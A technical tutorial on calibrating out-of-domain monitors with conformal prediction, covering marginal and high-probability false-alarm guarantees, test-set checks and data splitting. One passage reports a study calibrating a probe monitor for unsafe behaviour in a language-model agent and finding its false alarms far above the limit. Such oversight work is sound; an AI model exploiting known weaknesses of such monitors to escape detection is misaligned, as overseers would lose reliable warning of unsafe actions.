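The bound of 10/200 is a marginal guarantee, so it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. Imagine many teams that each collect 199 calibration inputs, set a threshold, and then check one new in-domain input. On average, at most 5% of the teams see a false alarm. But a real team checks many inputs against one calibration set, and if its threshold happens to be low, its false-alarm rate stays above 5%. Bates and colleagues think the marginal guarantee may be too weak for such a team.

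Averaging over inputs also allows false alarms to concentrate on one kind of input. Suppose 4% of a car's in-domain images show night scenes. A monitor that flags all of them and 1% of the other images has a false-alarm rate just under 5%, but it is useless at night. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes calibrating prediction sets separately for each group, which works equally well for a monitor. Each group then has its own threshold and guarantee, and needs its own calibration data. Calibrating the vertical collision-avoidance monitor separately for each of the nine possible previous advisories, with a 10% limit, would require at least nine records per advisory, including the rare ones.

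### The German Aerospace Center's test of the rule

Christensen and colleagues use the rule to set the cut-off of their kernel regions. Affinity is high for familiar inputs, so they reverse the rule and use the kth lowest of the N calibration affinities as the cut-off, where k = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, this time rounding down. The monitor flags inputs with a lower affinity. With 199 records and an alpha of 5%, k is 10, and the 10th lowest affinity belongs to the same record as the 10th highest score. The minimum calibration set size is also the same, because k has to be at least 1.

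The procedure calibrates on −ln(1 − a) instead of the affinity a. The two rank all inputs identically in theory, but a computer rounds affinities very close to 1 to exactly 1. When affinities were calculated directly, 26.3% of the test points for VCAS, the vertical system, were rounded this way and became indistinguishable. If the designer has also supplied out-of-domain examples, the procedure checks that the highest affinity allowed for them is below the calibrated cut-off, since the monitor could otherwise accept them.

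Christensen and colleagues tested the calibration on three artificial domains with known boundaries: a square with a corner cut off, a ring, and a five-dimensional cube trimmed by a plane and a sphere. They drew pools of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 in-domain records, and used half of each pool to build the region and the other half to calibrate it. They then tested the region on 5,000 new points inside the domain and 5,000 outside. They repeated this 20 times.

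| Allowed false-alarm rate | Observed range |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% to 1.10% |
| 5% | 4.93% to 5.23% |
| 10% | 9.85% to 10.35% |

The figures in these ranges are presumably averages over the 20 repetitions, because the ranges are too narrow to describe individual monitors. With 250 calibration records and a 10% limit, chance typically moves a single monitor's rate by almost two percentage points. Averages are the right figures to compare with a marginal guarantee, and an average over only 20 monitors can be slightly above the limit by chance. The low end of the 1% row comes from rounding. With 250 records, α(N + 1) is 2.51, which rounds down to 2, so the expected rate is 2/251, or 0.8%.

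The regions excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of the points outside the domains. The calibration did not guarantee this, since Christensen and colleagues say it controls only false exclusions. But it found useful cut-offs where a guess would have failed. In a separate comparison on the five-dimensional domain, a fixed affinity cut-off of 0.5 accepted 86.4% of the outside points, because nearly all the useful cut-offs there are very close to 1.

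### What the rule did with aviation data

The results for the two collision-avoidance networks look much worse at first. With a 10% limit, the monitor accepted only 59% of the test points inside the VCAS specification and 46% of those inside the HCAS specification. But over 99% of the points it accepted were inside the specification.

A looser cut-off would not have helped much with VCAS. Even at the lowest cut-off tested, an affinity of 10⁻¹⁶, the share of accepted points inside the domain was only 63.3%. For HCAS it was 65.5%, so calibration accounts for more of the shortfall there, about 19 percentage points compared with 4 for VCAS. The rest comes from gaps in the recorded data, which no choice of alpha can fill.

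The shortfall is probably even larger than these percentages indicate, because only half the test points were spread evenly and the other half lay near recorded states. For VCAS, 78.9% of all the points were inside the specification, and the monitor accepted 63.3% of those, or 49.9% of the whole test set. That is almost exactly the share of points near recorded states, so the monitor probably rejected nearly all the evenly spread points, even at the loosest cut-off. If so, the region covers very little of the VCAS box by volume, and the 59% mainly reflects where the researchers placed their test points.

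The 10% limit applies only to states that arise the way the recorded ones did. If an aircraft enters a part of the box that has no records, the monitor will probably raise an alarm, even though the specification allows the state. To prevent these alarms, the designer needs records from those conditions in both the fitting set and the calibration set.

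## How far one calibrated monitor can stray from alpha

With 199 calibration inputs and an alpha of 5%, the threshold is the 10th largest calibration score. The false-alarm rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets, but each calibrated monitor has its own fixed rate, which nobody knows exactly because it depends on the full distribution of in-domain scores. If that rate is 8%, the monitor and every copy of it will each flag about 800 of every 10,000 in-domain inputs, instead of 500, for as long as they are in service.

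*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with Conformal P-values* (Lei, 2021) contrasts the average guarantee with a stronger one that covers the calibration set in hand. The stronger guarantee is possible because a designer can calculate how likely each false-alarm rate is without knowing how the scores are distributed.

### Why the rate follows a Beta distribution

Let m be the threshold's position counted from the highest calibration score, so m = 10 in the example. The calculation assumes that the scores are continuous, so no two are equal, and that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the in-domain distribution. The exchangeability assumption used for the average isn't enough here.

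1. For each calibration input, take the share of all in-domain inputs that would score higher. The designer can't compute this tail share, but it is a definite number between 0 and 1.
2. An in-domain input has a tail share of 5% or less exactly when it is among the strangest 5%, which has a probability of 5%. The same holds for every other percentage, so tail shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
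3. The monitor flags everything that scores above the threshold. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the tail share of the calibration input that set the threshold, which is the mth smallest tail share.
4. This rate exceeds a value x exactly when at most m − 1 of the n calibration inputs have tail shares of x or less. Each input has one independently with probability x, so the binomial formula applies:

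P(rate > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j inputs out of n. These probabilities define the Beta distribution with parameters m and n + 1 − m. Its mean p is m/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)/(n + 2)].

In the example, the monitor's false-alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets. About 46% of calibration sets produce a monitor with a rate above 5%, and one in twenty produces a monitor with a rate above 7.8%.

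Bates and colleagues point out that the spread relative to alpha shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), so a lower alpha requires much more data for the same relative precision. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a 10% limit, the probability of a rate above 12% is only about 0.5%. With the same inputs and a 1% limit, the probability of a rate above 1.5% is about 3%, because only about 16 scores determine the threshold.

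*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* tests the formula on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. It divides about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, calibrates a detector at 10% on each, and estimates the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates has parameters very close to the predicted ones. For sets of this size, the predicted standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points.

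Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, calibrated a monitor for a self-driving car that predicts how pedestrians will move. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car ignores the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. They aimed for an error rate of 4% and got 4.4% with their one calibration set. (Anyone reusing their theorem should check the order of the Beta parameters, which is right only if the threshold's position is counted from the highest score, while their text counts from the lowest.)

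### Choosing a threshold that holds with high probability

To guarantee the rate of the one monitor actually calibrated, the designer chooses a second number, delta, which is the highest acceptable probability that the calibration set leads to a false-alarm rate above alpha. The designer then uses the largest m that satisfies

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved that this condition is sufficient for any score. For continuous scores it is also necessary, so a larger m would break the guarantee.

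With 199 calibration inputs and alpha and delta both set to 5%, the sum is 0.461 for m = 10, 0.064 for m = 6 and 0.027 for m = 5, so the threshold moves from the 10th largest score to the 5th largest. The false-alarm rate now averages 2.5%. It exceeds 5% with probability 2.7%, and 7% with probability of about 0.15%.

A designer who doesn't want to move the threshold can keep it at the 10th largest score and state a weaker guarantee. By the same formula, that monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 7.8% with 95% probability.

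The smallest possible m is 1, which puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. The condition then reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ and gives the smallest usable calibration set:

| Alpha | Smallest set for the average guarantee | Smallest set for a delta of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The sets in the last column are about three times as large because n has to be roughly ln(1/δ)/α, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, a much smaller delta requires only a moderately larger set. At an alpha of 5%, reducing delta from 5% to one in a million raises the minimum n from 59 to 270, whereas reducing alpha to 0.1% while leaving delta at 5% raises it to 2,995.

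Vovk also gives a simpler condition based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. It needs no binomial sums, but for an alpha and delta of 5%, it requires more than 599 calibration inputs, ten times as many as the exact rule.

### What delta refers to

Delta describes the calibration procedure before anyone has seen the data. Once the threshold is set, the monitor's false-alarm rate is either above alpha or not. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, therefore interpret the guarantee as how often the procedure would succeed if it were repeated with new calibration sets. They add that the levels have to be chosen in advance, and criticise earlier work on safety verification in which a level depended on the calibration data.

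Each recalibration with fresh data is another chance to draw an unlucky calibration set. If a team recalibrates 20 times with a delta of 5%, the probability that at least one of its monitors exceeds alpha can be as high as 64%. The team can divide delta by 20 to keep the overall probability at or below 5%. At an alpha of 5%, this raises the smallest usable calibration set from 59 examples to 117.

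Coppola and Mazo also show that a procedure can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless. Their example has two calibration inputs and a score that is always 0 or 1, but the same thing happens with larger sets. Suppose a yes-or-no detector scores 8% of in-domain inputs as 1 and the rest as 0, and the designer calibrates it with n = 199 and m = 5. With probability 99.97%, at least five calibration inputs score 1, so the threshold is 1 and the monitor accepts everything. In the remaining cases the threshold is 0 and the false-alarm rate is 8%. The monitor satisfies the 5% limit with a probability well above 95%, but only because calibration almost always produces a monitor that never raises an alarm. The guarantee also does not show how often the original detector flags in-domain inputs. Coppola and Mazo recommend estimating that rate with ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion.

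### The same rule in control theory

The same binomial sum appears in the probabilistic scaling theorem of Mammarella and colleagues, which addresses a different problem, fitting a region inside randomly varying constraints. Their procedure keeps the rth smallest of the scales computed from N sampled constraints. If the binomial sum up to r − 1 is at most delta, then with probability at least 1 − delta, every point of the scaled region violates a random constraint with probability at most alpha.

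For a monitor, the designer instead keeps the mth largest of the calibration inputs' scales. The condition is the same as Vovk's, with m in place of r and n in place of N.

Mammarella and colleagues also give a sample size that is always sufficient, so that the user doesn't have to search for r:

N ≥ (7.47/α) ln(1/δ), with r = αN/2, rounded up

For an alpha and delta of 5%, this gives 448 samples and r = 12. The actual probability of failure is then about 0.5%, a tenth of what delta allows. The exact condition would allow r = 15 with the same 448 samples. Raising the factor of one half in the formula for r also moves the threshold closer to the one for the average guarantee. But raising it to 0.8 increases the constant from 7.47 to about 49.5, and the required number of samples to nearly 3,000.

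Scaling a region doesn't by itself provide this stronger guarantee. In 2024, Carlevaro and colleagues combined their scalable classifiers with conformal prediction using the ordinary conformal threshold, so their limit on unsafe inputs again holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Corrections for one score, several scores and every alpha

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) keeps the conformal p-value but compares it with a threshold lower than alpha. Reehorst and Schniter find the threshold by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval. At each step, they calculate the false-alarm rate that the Beta distribution exceeds with probability delta and check whether it is below alpha. With 199 calibration inputs and alpha and delta both set to 5%, the search ends between 0.025 and 0.03. This puts the cutoff at the 5th largest calibration score, the same as the binomial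 rule.

Their detector combines up to 24 scores into one before calibration, so it needs only one correction. But the detection rates they report don't account for the detections lost to this correction, because they set the thresholds in those experiments to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the test data.

Magesh and Veeravalli's group calibrates the scores separately. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022), each of K scores has its own p-value, and the monitor sorts them from smallest to largest. It raises an alarm if, for any i from 1 to K, the ith smallest p-value is at most

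αi / [K × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores. The factor c, which is greater than 1, allows for an unlucky calibration set. A larger c makes the thresholds stricter but reduces the number of calibration inputs needed for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ.

These thresholds become very strict when there are many scores. With eleven scores, a 10% limit and c = 2, a single score can trigger an alarm only if its p-value is about 0.0015 or less. The 5,000 calibration images used in the experiments are then too few to meet the paper's sufficient condition at any delta, although they can meet it with a larger c.

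The combination still improved detection. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, Magesh and colleagues compared methods at a 10% false-alarm rate on images from four other collections. Combining eleven scores detected 97.0% to 98.0% of these images, while a single Mahalanobis score detected 82.8% to 91.0%.

Bates and colleagues correct the p-values for all values of alpha at once. They consider n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which behave like the tail shares. They find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest number is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n. The monitor then replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

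With 1,000 calibration inputs and a delta of 10%, one version of this correction turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.0377. If the designer had fixed that threshold in advance, the Beta distribution would give a bound of about 0.031. The corrected value is higher because it remains valid even when the designer chooses a threshold after seeing the whole curve of false-alarm bounds.

One way to choose the limits is the DKWM inequality, a standard bound for estimated distributions. It adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.04 in this case, which makes it hard to flag anything at a low alpha. The generalized Simes inequality raises the smallest p-values much less, from 0.001 to 0.0046. But with the recommended settings and a 5% limit, the monitor then flags at most about 3.75% of in-domain inputs on average, even with a very large calibration set. Bates and colleagues therefore also use simulation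 to construct limits that stay close to the Simes limits for very small p-values and are less strict for larger ones.

A shared calibration set is a bigger problem when a system pools evidence from many inputs. Fisher's method, for example, tests whether a whole batch is in-domain by adding up the logarithms of the inputs' p-values. An unlucky calibration set shifts all the p-values together, so the small errors accumulate. Bates and colleagues show that when both sets are large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time on average. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

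### What the correction does to benchmark results

Published comparisons of detectors have the same problem, because they estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of in-domain test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* recalculates the results of 18 methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using the simulated limits of Bates and colleagues with a delta of 1%. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-domain input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-domain one. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

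The correction typically lowered AUROC by 1 to 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with out-of-domain images that resemble the training data, the best method's AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. The paper calls this significant, since new methods often beat the previous best by a fraction of a point. But the correction lowers all the methods' scores by similar amounts, and in each of the benchmark's six main comparisons, the same method was best before and after the correction. The correction therefore affects what a developer can promise about a detector more than which detector to choose. On ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark with generally much smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and varied more between data sets.

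### The price in missed detections

The larger accepted region lets more out-of-domain inputs through, and how many more depends on the scores. Suppose in-domain scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and out-of-domain scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the monitor misses 9% of out-of-domain inputs. The table shows what happens when alpha and delta are both 5% and the threshold is at the point where the false-alarm rate equals its average.

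| Calibration inputs | Threshold for the average guarantee | Threshold for a delta of 5% | Average false-alarm rate with delta | Missed detections with delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd largest | largest | 1.7% | 19% |
| 199 | 10th largest | 5th largest | 2.5% | 15% |
| 1,999 | 100th largest | 84th largest | 4.2% | 10% |

With a very large calibration set, the average false-alarm rate barely has to fall. With 100,000 independent records, a 10% limit and a delta of 5%, the designers of the collision-avoidance monitors would have to lower it by only about 0.16 percentage points. Successive states of the same encounter are not independent, though, so 100,000 such records would give less precision than the formula assumes.

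## What the post-calibration test set adds

The guarantees so far assume that new in-domain inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration data, and that the deployed code computes scores exactly as it did during calibration. The post-calibration test set can check both assumptions. The number of alarms on in-domain test inputs gives an estimate of this particular monitor's false-alarm rate, and an implausible number points to a distribution mismatch or a bug. The number of alarms on out-of-domain inputs of a known kind gives a detection rate for that kind, which calibration on in-domain data doesn't provide.

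### Estimating the rate of one monitor

Suppose the designer sets the monitor's threshold at the 10th largest of 199 calibration scores, then tests the monitor on 300 fresh in-domain inputs. The monitor's false-alarm rate is fixed but unknown. If the test inputs are independent draws from the in-domain distribution, the number of alarms K follows a binomial distribution with 300 trials and that rate.

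The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 95% confidence, its lower end L and upper end U satisfy

P(K or more alarms, if the rate is L) = 2.5%

P(K or fewer alarms, if the rate is U) = 2.5%

The interval is 2.8% to 8.1% with 15 alarms and 5.2% to 11.7% with 24. The calculation doesn't use the calibration data, so the intervals are valid however the designer chose the threshold, provided the choice didn't depend on the test inputs.

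A test set of this size is a poor substitute for calibration, though. Using 300 test inputs alone, the designer can show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% only if the monitor raises 8 alarms or fewer. A monitor with a rate of exactly 5% raises that few only 3.4% of the time. Even the stricter monitor with a delta of 5%, whose threshold is the 5th largest calibration score, does so only about 65% of the time.

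### When a count is suspicious

On average, the monitor with the threshold at the 10th largest score should raise 15 alarms on the 300 inputs. Suppose it raises 24. If its false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, the standard deviation of the count would be

√(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.8

so 24 alarms would be 2.4 standard deviations too many. The probability of 24 or more would be 1.7%, and the designer might start looking for a fault.

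But calibration doesn't set the rate to exactly 5%. The rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, and the count then varies around whatever rate the monitor happens to have. The combination is called a beta-binomial distribution. For n calibration inputs, N test inputs and an average rate p, the standard deviation of the count is

√[N p (1 − p) × (n + N + 1)/(n + 2)]

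The standard deviation here is √(14.25 × 500/201), or just under 6. The 24 alarms are now only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of 24 or more is 8.7%, so the count is unremarkable.

The card argument gives the same probability. If nothing is wrong, the 199 calibration scores and 300 test scores are like 499 shuffled cards. The monitor raises at least 24 alarms exactly when at most nine of the 33 highest scores belong to calibration inputs, which happens in 8.7% of the possible arrangements.

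The exact interval for 24 alarms excludes 5%, so this monitor's rate is probably above 5%. The procedure still passes the beta-binomial check, because even when everything works, it produces a rate above 5% for 46% of calibration sets. This is a problem for a designer who needs this monitor to stay below 5%, but it isn't evidence of a bug.

| Alarms among 300 inputs | Probability of at least this many if the rate is exactly 5% | Probability with calibration uncertainty |
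|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.9% | 13% or more |
| 24 | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| 27 | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 32 | below 0.01% | 1.0% |

A very low count can also indicate a mistake. The probability of no alarms is about 0.009%, so a designer who sees none should suspect, for example, an infinite threshold or a score with the wrong sign.

The check can still miss real problems. If the designer investigates at 27 or more alarms, a monitor with a rate of 10% triggers an investigation about three times in four, but one with a rate of 8% does so less than one time in three. A larger test set helps only up to a point, because even with unlimited test inputs, the observed rate would vary by 1.5 percentage points between calibration sets. Detecting a small mismatch therefore requires a large calibration set as well.

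*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends another check, which is to mix the calibration and test scores, split them again at random many times, and average the resulting error rates. This takes little compute because the scores are computed only once. But if no two scores are equal, the average over all possible splits is exactly 10/200 for any pool of scores, even one that mixes two different distributions. The check can therefore reveal an error in the threshold code, but not a mismatch between the calibration data and the test data.

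For the same reason, a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration set can't show whether the pool resembles future inputs. To check that, the designer needs test data collected separately, for example in a later month.

### A mismatch that chance does not explain

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the beta-binomial check to a monitor that looks for signs of unsafe behaviour in a language-model agent's internal activations. This isn't an out-of-domain monitor, but its threshold comes from the same kind of rule, with safe cases in place of in-domain inputs.

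With 100 calibration cases and a 10% limit on false alarms, Gao set the threshold at the 5th largest score. Under the Beta distribution, there was then a 95% probability that the false-alarm rate was at most 8.92%. On the test data, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%. The exact interval for the rate is 10.6% to 29.3%, which is entirely above the limit.

The average rate of 5/101 would have produced about four false alarms. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the beta-binomial probability of 14 or more would be 0.0017, so Gao concludes that they came from different distributions. A binomial calculation that treated the average rate as exact would have given a probability of about 1 in 60,000, exaggerating the evidence a hundredfold. Both calculations lead to the same conclusion here, but they led to different conclusions for 24 alarms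 in 300.

In another setting, Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases. A 10% limit required 29 and a 5% limit 59, so no finite threshold met either limit. The monitor raised no alarms on the test data because its threshold was infinite, so Gao reports that it abstained rather than that it achieved a false-alarm rate of zero.

### Detection on named out-of-domain sets

The designer can also run the frozen monitor on out-of-domain inputs, such as foggy images for a monitor built from clear ones. The same exact interval applies to the missed-detection rate, which is the share of these inputs that the monitor accepts. If it accepts none of 100 independent foggy images, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0 to 3.6%.

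In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) calibrated an out-of-domain detector for a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They limited false alarms to 5% and then tested the detector on 10,000 shrunken images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. It flagged more than 99% of them. Sampling error is negligible with so many images, but the detection rate could be quite different for photographs that look more like CIFAR-10. Reports should therefore name the out-of-domain set alongside any detection rate.

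These sets should also be new to the designer. If the designer used foggy images to shape the accepted region or to choose between two scores, the detection rate on those images will look too good, just as the false-alarm rate does on the fitting data.

### Why adjusting the monitor uses up the test set

Suppose the designer sees 24 alarms and raises the threshold until only 15 of the 300 test inputs exceed it. The observed rate is no longer evidence that the monitor works, because the designer chose the threshold to make it 5%. The test inputs have become calibration data, and the designer has used them incorrectly, since a threshold at the 16th largest of 300 scores gives an average false-alarm rate of 16/301, or 5.3%.

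The designer can make better use of the test scores by combining them with the calibration scores and applying the calibration rule again. With 499 scores, the threshold is the 25th largest, and the average error rate is exactly 5%. The standard deviation of the error rate falls from 1.5 to about 1 percentage point. But this leaves no test data, so the designer needs a new set to check the new threshold.

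Combining the sets makes sense only if they come from the same distribution. After a count as improbable as Gao's, the designer should first find out why the sets differ. The decision to combine them also shouldn't depend on the count. If the designer combines them only after seeing few alarms, to lower the threshold, the average false-alarm rate exceeds 5%.

Choosing between monitors has a similar effect, even if nobody changes a threshold. A monitor with an alarm rate of 8% has about a 3% chance of raising 15 alarms or fewer on 300 inputs. If a designer tests ten such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one raises 15 or fewer is about 26%. Picking that monitor and reporting its test result would understate its alarm rate. Similarly, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, calculate that 50 independent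 tests, each with a 1% chance of a false success, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one.

The same thing can happen to a calibration set during training. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) train a classifier with artificial outliers and use calibration scores to decide how far from the real data to place them. The classifier adapts to these outliers, so the calibration data influence the scores they would later calibrate. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore set the final threshold with a second calibration set that is not used in training.

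### Proposing candidates on one set and certifying them on another

A designer who wants to compare several monitors can plan for the comparison in advance. *Learn then Test* turns the choice into a series of hypothesis tests. For a monitor, it works as follows:

1. Use the fitting set, or other data set aside for the purpose, to propose a finite list of N candidates. They can differ in score, shape and threshold.
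2. Run every candidate on a separate certification set of n in-domain inputs and count its alarms.
3. For each candidate, compute the probability that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly alpha would raise that few alarms or fewer. This is the p-value for the hypothesis that the candidate's rate is above alpha.
4. Certify every candidate whose p-value is at most δ/N.

A low p-value here is evidence that the candidate meets the limit, whereas a low conformal p-value is evidence that an input is out-of-domain.

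Dividing δ by N is the Bonferroni correction, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate meets the limit. The designer can then choose any of them, even using the certification data to decide.

Suppose the designer proposes an ellipsoid, a set of boxes and a kernel region, and certifies them on 300 inputs with alpha and delta both set to 5%. Each p-value must then be at most 1.67%.

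| Candidate | Alarms among 300 inputs | P-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 4 | 0.07% | yes |
| Boxes | 12 | 26% | no |
| Kernel region | 7 | 1.6% | yes |

The designer can now pick the ellipsoid or the kernel region, whichever detects more of the known out-of-domain examples. The boxes raised 12 alarms, only 4% of the inputs, so their rate may well be below 5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to certify them.

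The correction makes the test stricter as the list of candidates grows. A single candidate passes with up to 8 alarms on the 300 inputs. With ten candidates the maximum is 5 each, and with 50 it is 4. A designer with a long list therefore has to propose larger accepted regions, which miss more out-of-domain inputs.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The designer orders the candidates before looking at the certification data, usually starting with the one most likely to pass. Each candidate needs a p-value of at most δ, and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad candidate only if it passes the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

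If the candidates are regions of the same shape, it is natural to order them from largest to smallest. With 300 inputs, the procedure keeps shrinking the region as long as the region raises at most 8 alarms. On a fine enough grid of thresholds, the procedure stops just above the 9th largest score, the same threshold that the binomial rule gives for a delta of 5%. *Learn then Test* is therefore most useful when the candidates differ in more than size.

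The testing order can also be chosen from data, as long as the same data aren't used for certification. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this "split fixed-sequence testing". They use one part of the held-out data to order the candidates and fresh data to certify them in that order. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a related method called Pareto testing. It first discards any candidate that another one beats on every objective, such as false alarms and missed detections of known examples, and then tests the rest in a fixed order.

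In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose two thresholds together, using test sequences designed by hand rather than learned from data. The first threshold determined which images to flag, and the second determined how many possible labels to list for the rest. They limited false alarms to 5% and missing labels to 1%, allowed a 10% chance (delta) of exceeding these limits, and used 8,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, their procedure exceeded the limits about 10% of the time, which is consistent with delta.

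They had planned 1,000 evenly spaced candidate thresholds between 0 and 1, but all the detector's scores on CIFAR-10 lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only nine thresholds fell in the useful range. They rescaled the scores by hand, and note that they could have used the training data instead. Using the certification scores to place the thresholds would have weakened the guarantee.

### Dividing 1,000 records

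When the number of records is fixed, making one set larger leaves fewer records for the others. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues observe in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) that most implementations use fixed or arbitrary proportions without a principled reason. They study prediction intervals in regression, where a larger fitting set gives a more accurate model and a larger calibration set gives a more reliable threshold. The proportion that gives the shortest intervals depends on the model. This suggests that a monitor with a kernel region needs a larger share of the records for fitting than one with an ellipsoid, because the kernel region's shape depends on more of the data.

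A common older recommendation is to use half the data for fitting and half for calibration. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) argues that halving the fitting data can leave a model underfitted, and that later calibration does not restore its ability to tell cases apart. The paper instead tries calibrating on the validation data, or on the validation and training data together. For a monitor, calibrating on the fitting data would make the threshold too tight, which is the problem held-out data are meant to prevent.

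The running example uses 199 of its 1,000 records for calibration and 300 for testing, which leaves 501 for fitting. The table compares this split with three others at an alpha of 5%. The "spread" is the standard deviation of the monitor's false-alarm rate across calibration sets, in percentage points. The next column gives the average false-alarm rate if the designer also wants a delta of 5%, and the last gives the exact 95% interval if 5% of the test inputs trigger an alarm.

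| Fitting | Calibration | Test | Spread | Average rate with delta | Test interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801 | 99 | 100 | 2.2 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 601 | 299 | 100 | 1.3 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 501 | 199 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| 401 | 399 | 200 | 1.1 | 3.3% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

A small fitting set makes the monitor miss more out-of-domain inputs because it fits the in-domain data less well, though the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The designer can estimate this loss before choosing a split by fitting the monitor to smaller and smaller parts of the fitting set and measuring how many known out-of-domain examples it still detects. If the detection rate barely changes between 400 and 600 records, the extra 200 are more useful elsewhere.

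With a small calibration set, the false-alarm rate is less predictable, and a guarantee with a delta requires a larger accepted region. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the p-values also become coarse, which makes anomalies harder to detect when a later step needs very small p-values. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes, which would use all the available inputs in this example.

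A small test set leaves the monitor's own rate uncertain and can reveal only large mismatches. But if all 1,000 records come from the same source and the designer splits them at random, the second split in the table is a reasonable starting point. The test set then mainly catches bugs, and 100 records are enough for the worst of them, such as a reversed comparison that flags low scores instead of high ones and so flags about 95% of in-domain inputs. If 300 of the records come from a later month or a different site, it is better to keep those for testing because they can show whether the false-alarm rate holds under new conditions, even though this leaves fewer for calibration.

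When even 1,000 records are too few for a good fit, the designer can use cross-validation instead of separate fitting and calibration sets. With ten folds, the designer fits the detector ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data and scoring that tenth with the fitted detector. If the designer keeps 100 records for testing, each fit uses 810 of the remaining 900, and all 900 receive a held-out score. This takes more computation and gives a weaker guarantee than a plain split, so the separate test set becomes more important.

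## Guarantees on catching out-of-domain inputs

A designer can use in-domain records to limit only false alarms, no matter how the records are divided. For example, a monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but it misses 95% of out-of-domain inputs of every kind. Neither calibration nor a test on fresh in-domain inputs would reveal the problem.

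Real detectors can come close to this. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that on the OpenOOD benchmark, thresholds that accept 95% of in-domain images can also accept 60% to 96% of out-of-domain images. At 96%, the detector catches only 4% of out-of-domain images, slightly fewer than the 5% that flagging at the same rate at random would catch.

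The missed-detection rate depends on the out-of-domain scores, which calibration does not use. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where the in-domain mean is 0 and the out-of-domain mean is 3, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 9% of out-of-domain inputs. If the out-of-domain mean were 1, the same monitor would miss 74%.

### Why in-domain data cannot bound missed detections

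*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when an algorithm can learn from in-domain samples alone which inputs to reject. It extends their award-winning conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error any permitted monitor could achieve as the number of samples grows. The error must do so at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of in-domain and out-of-domain distributions.

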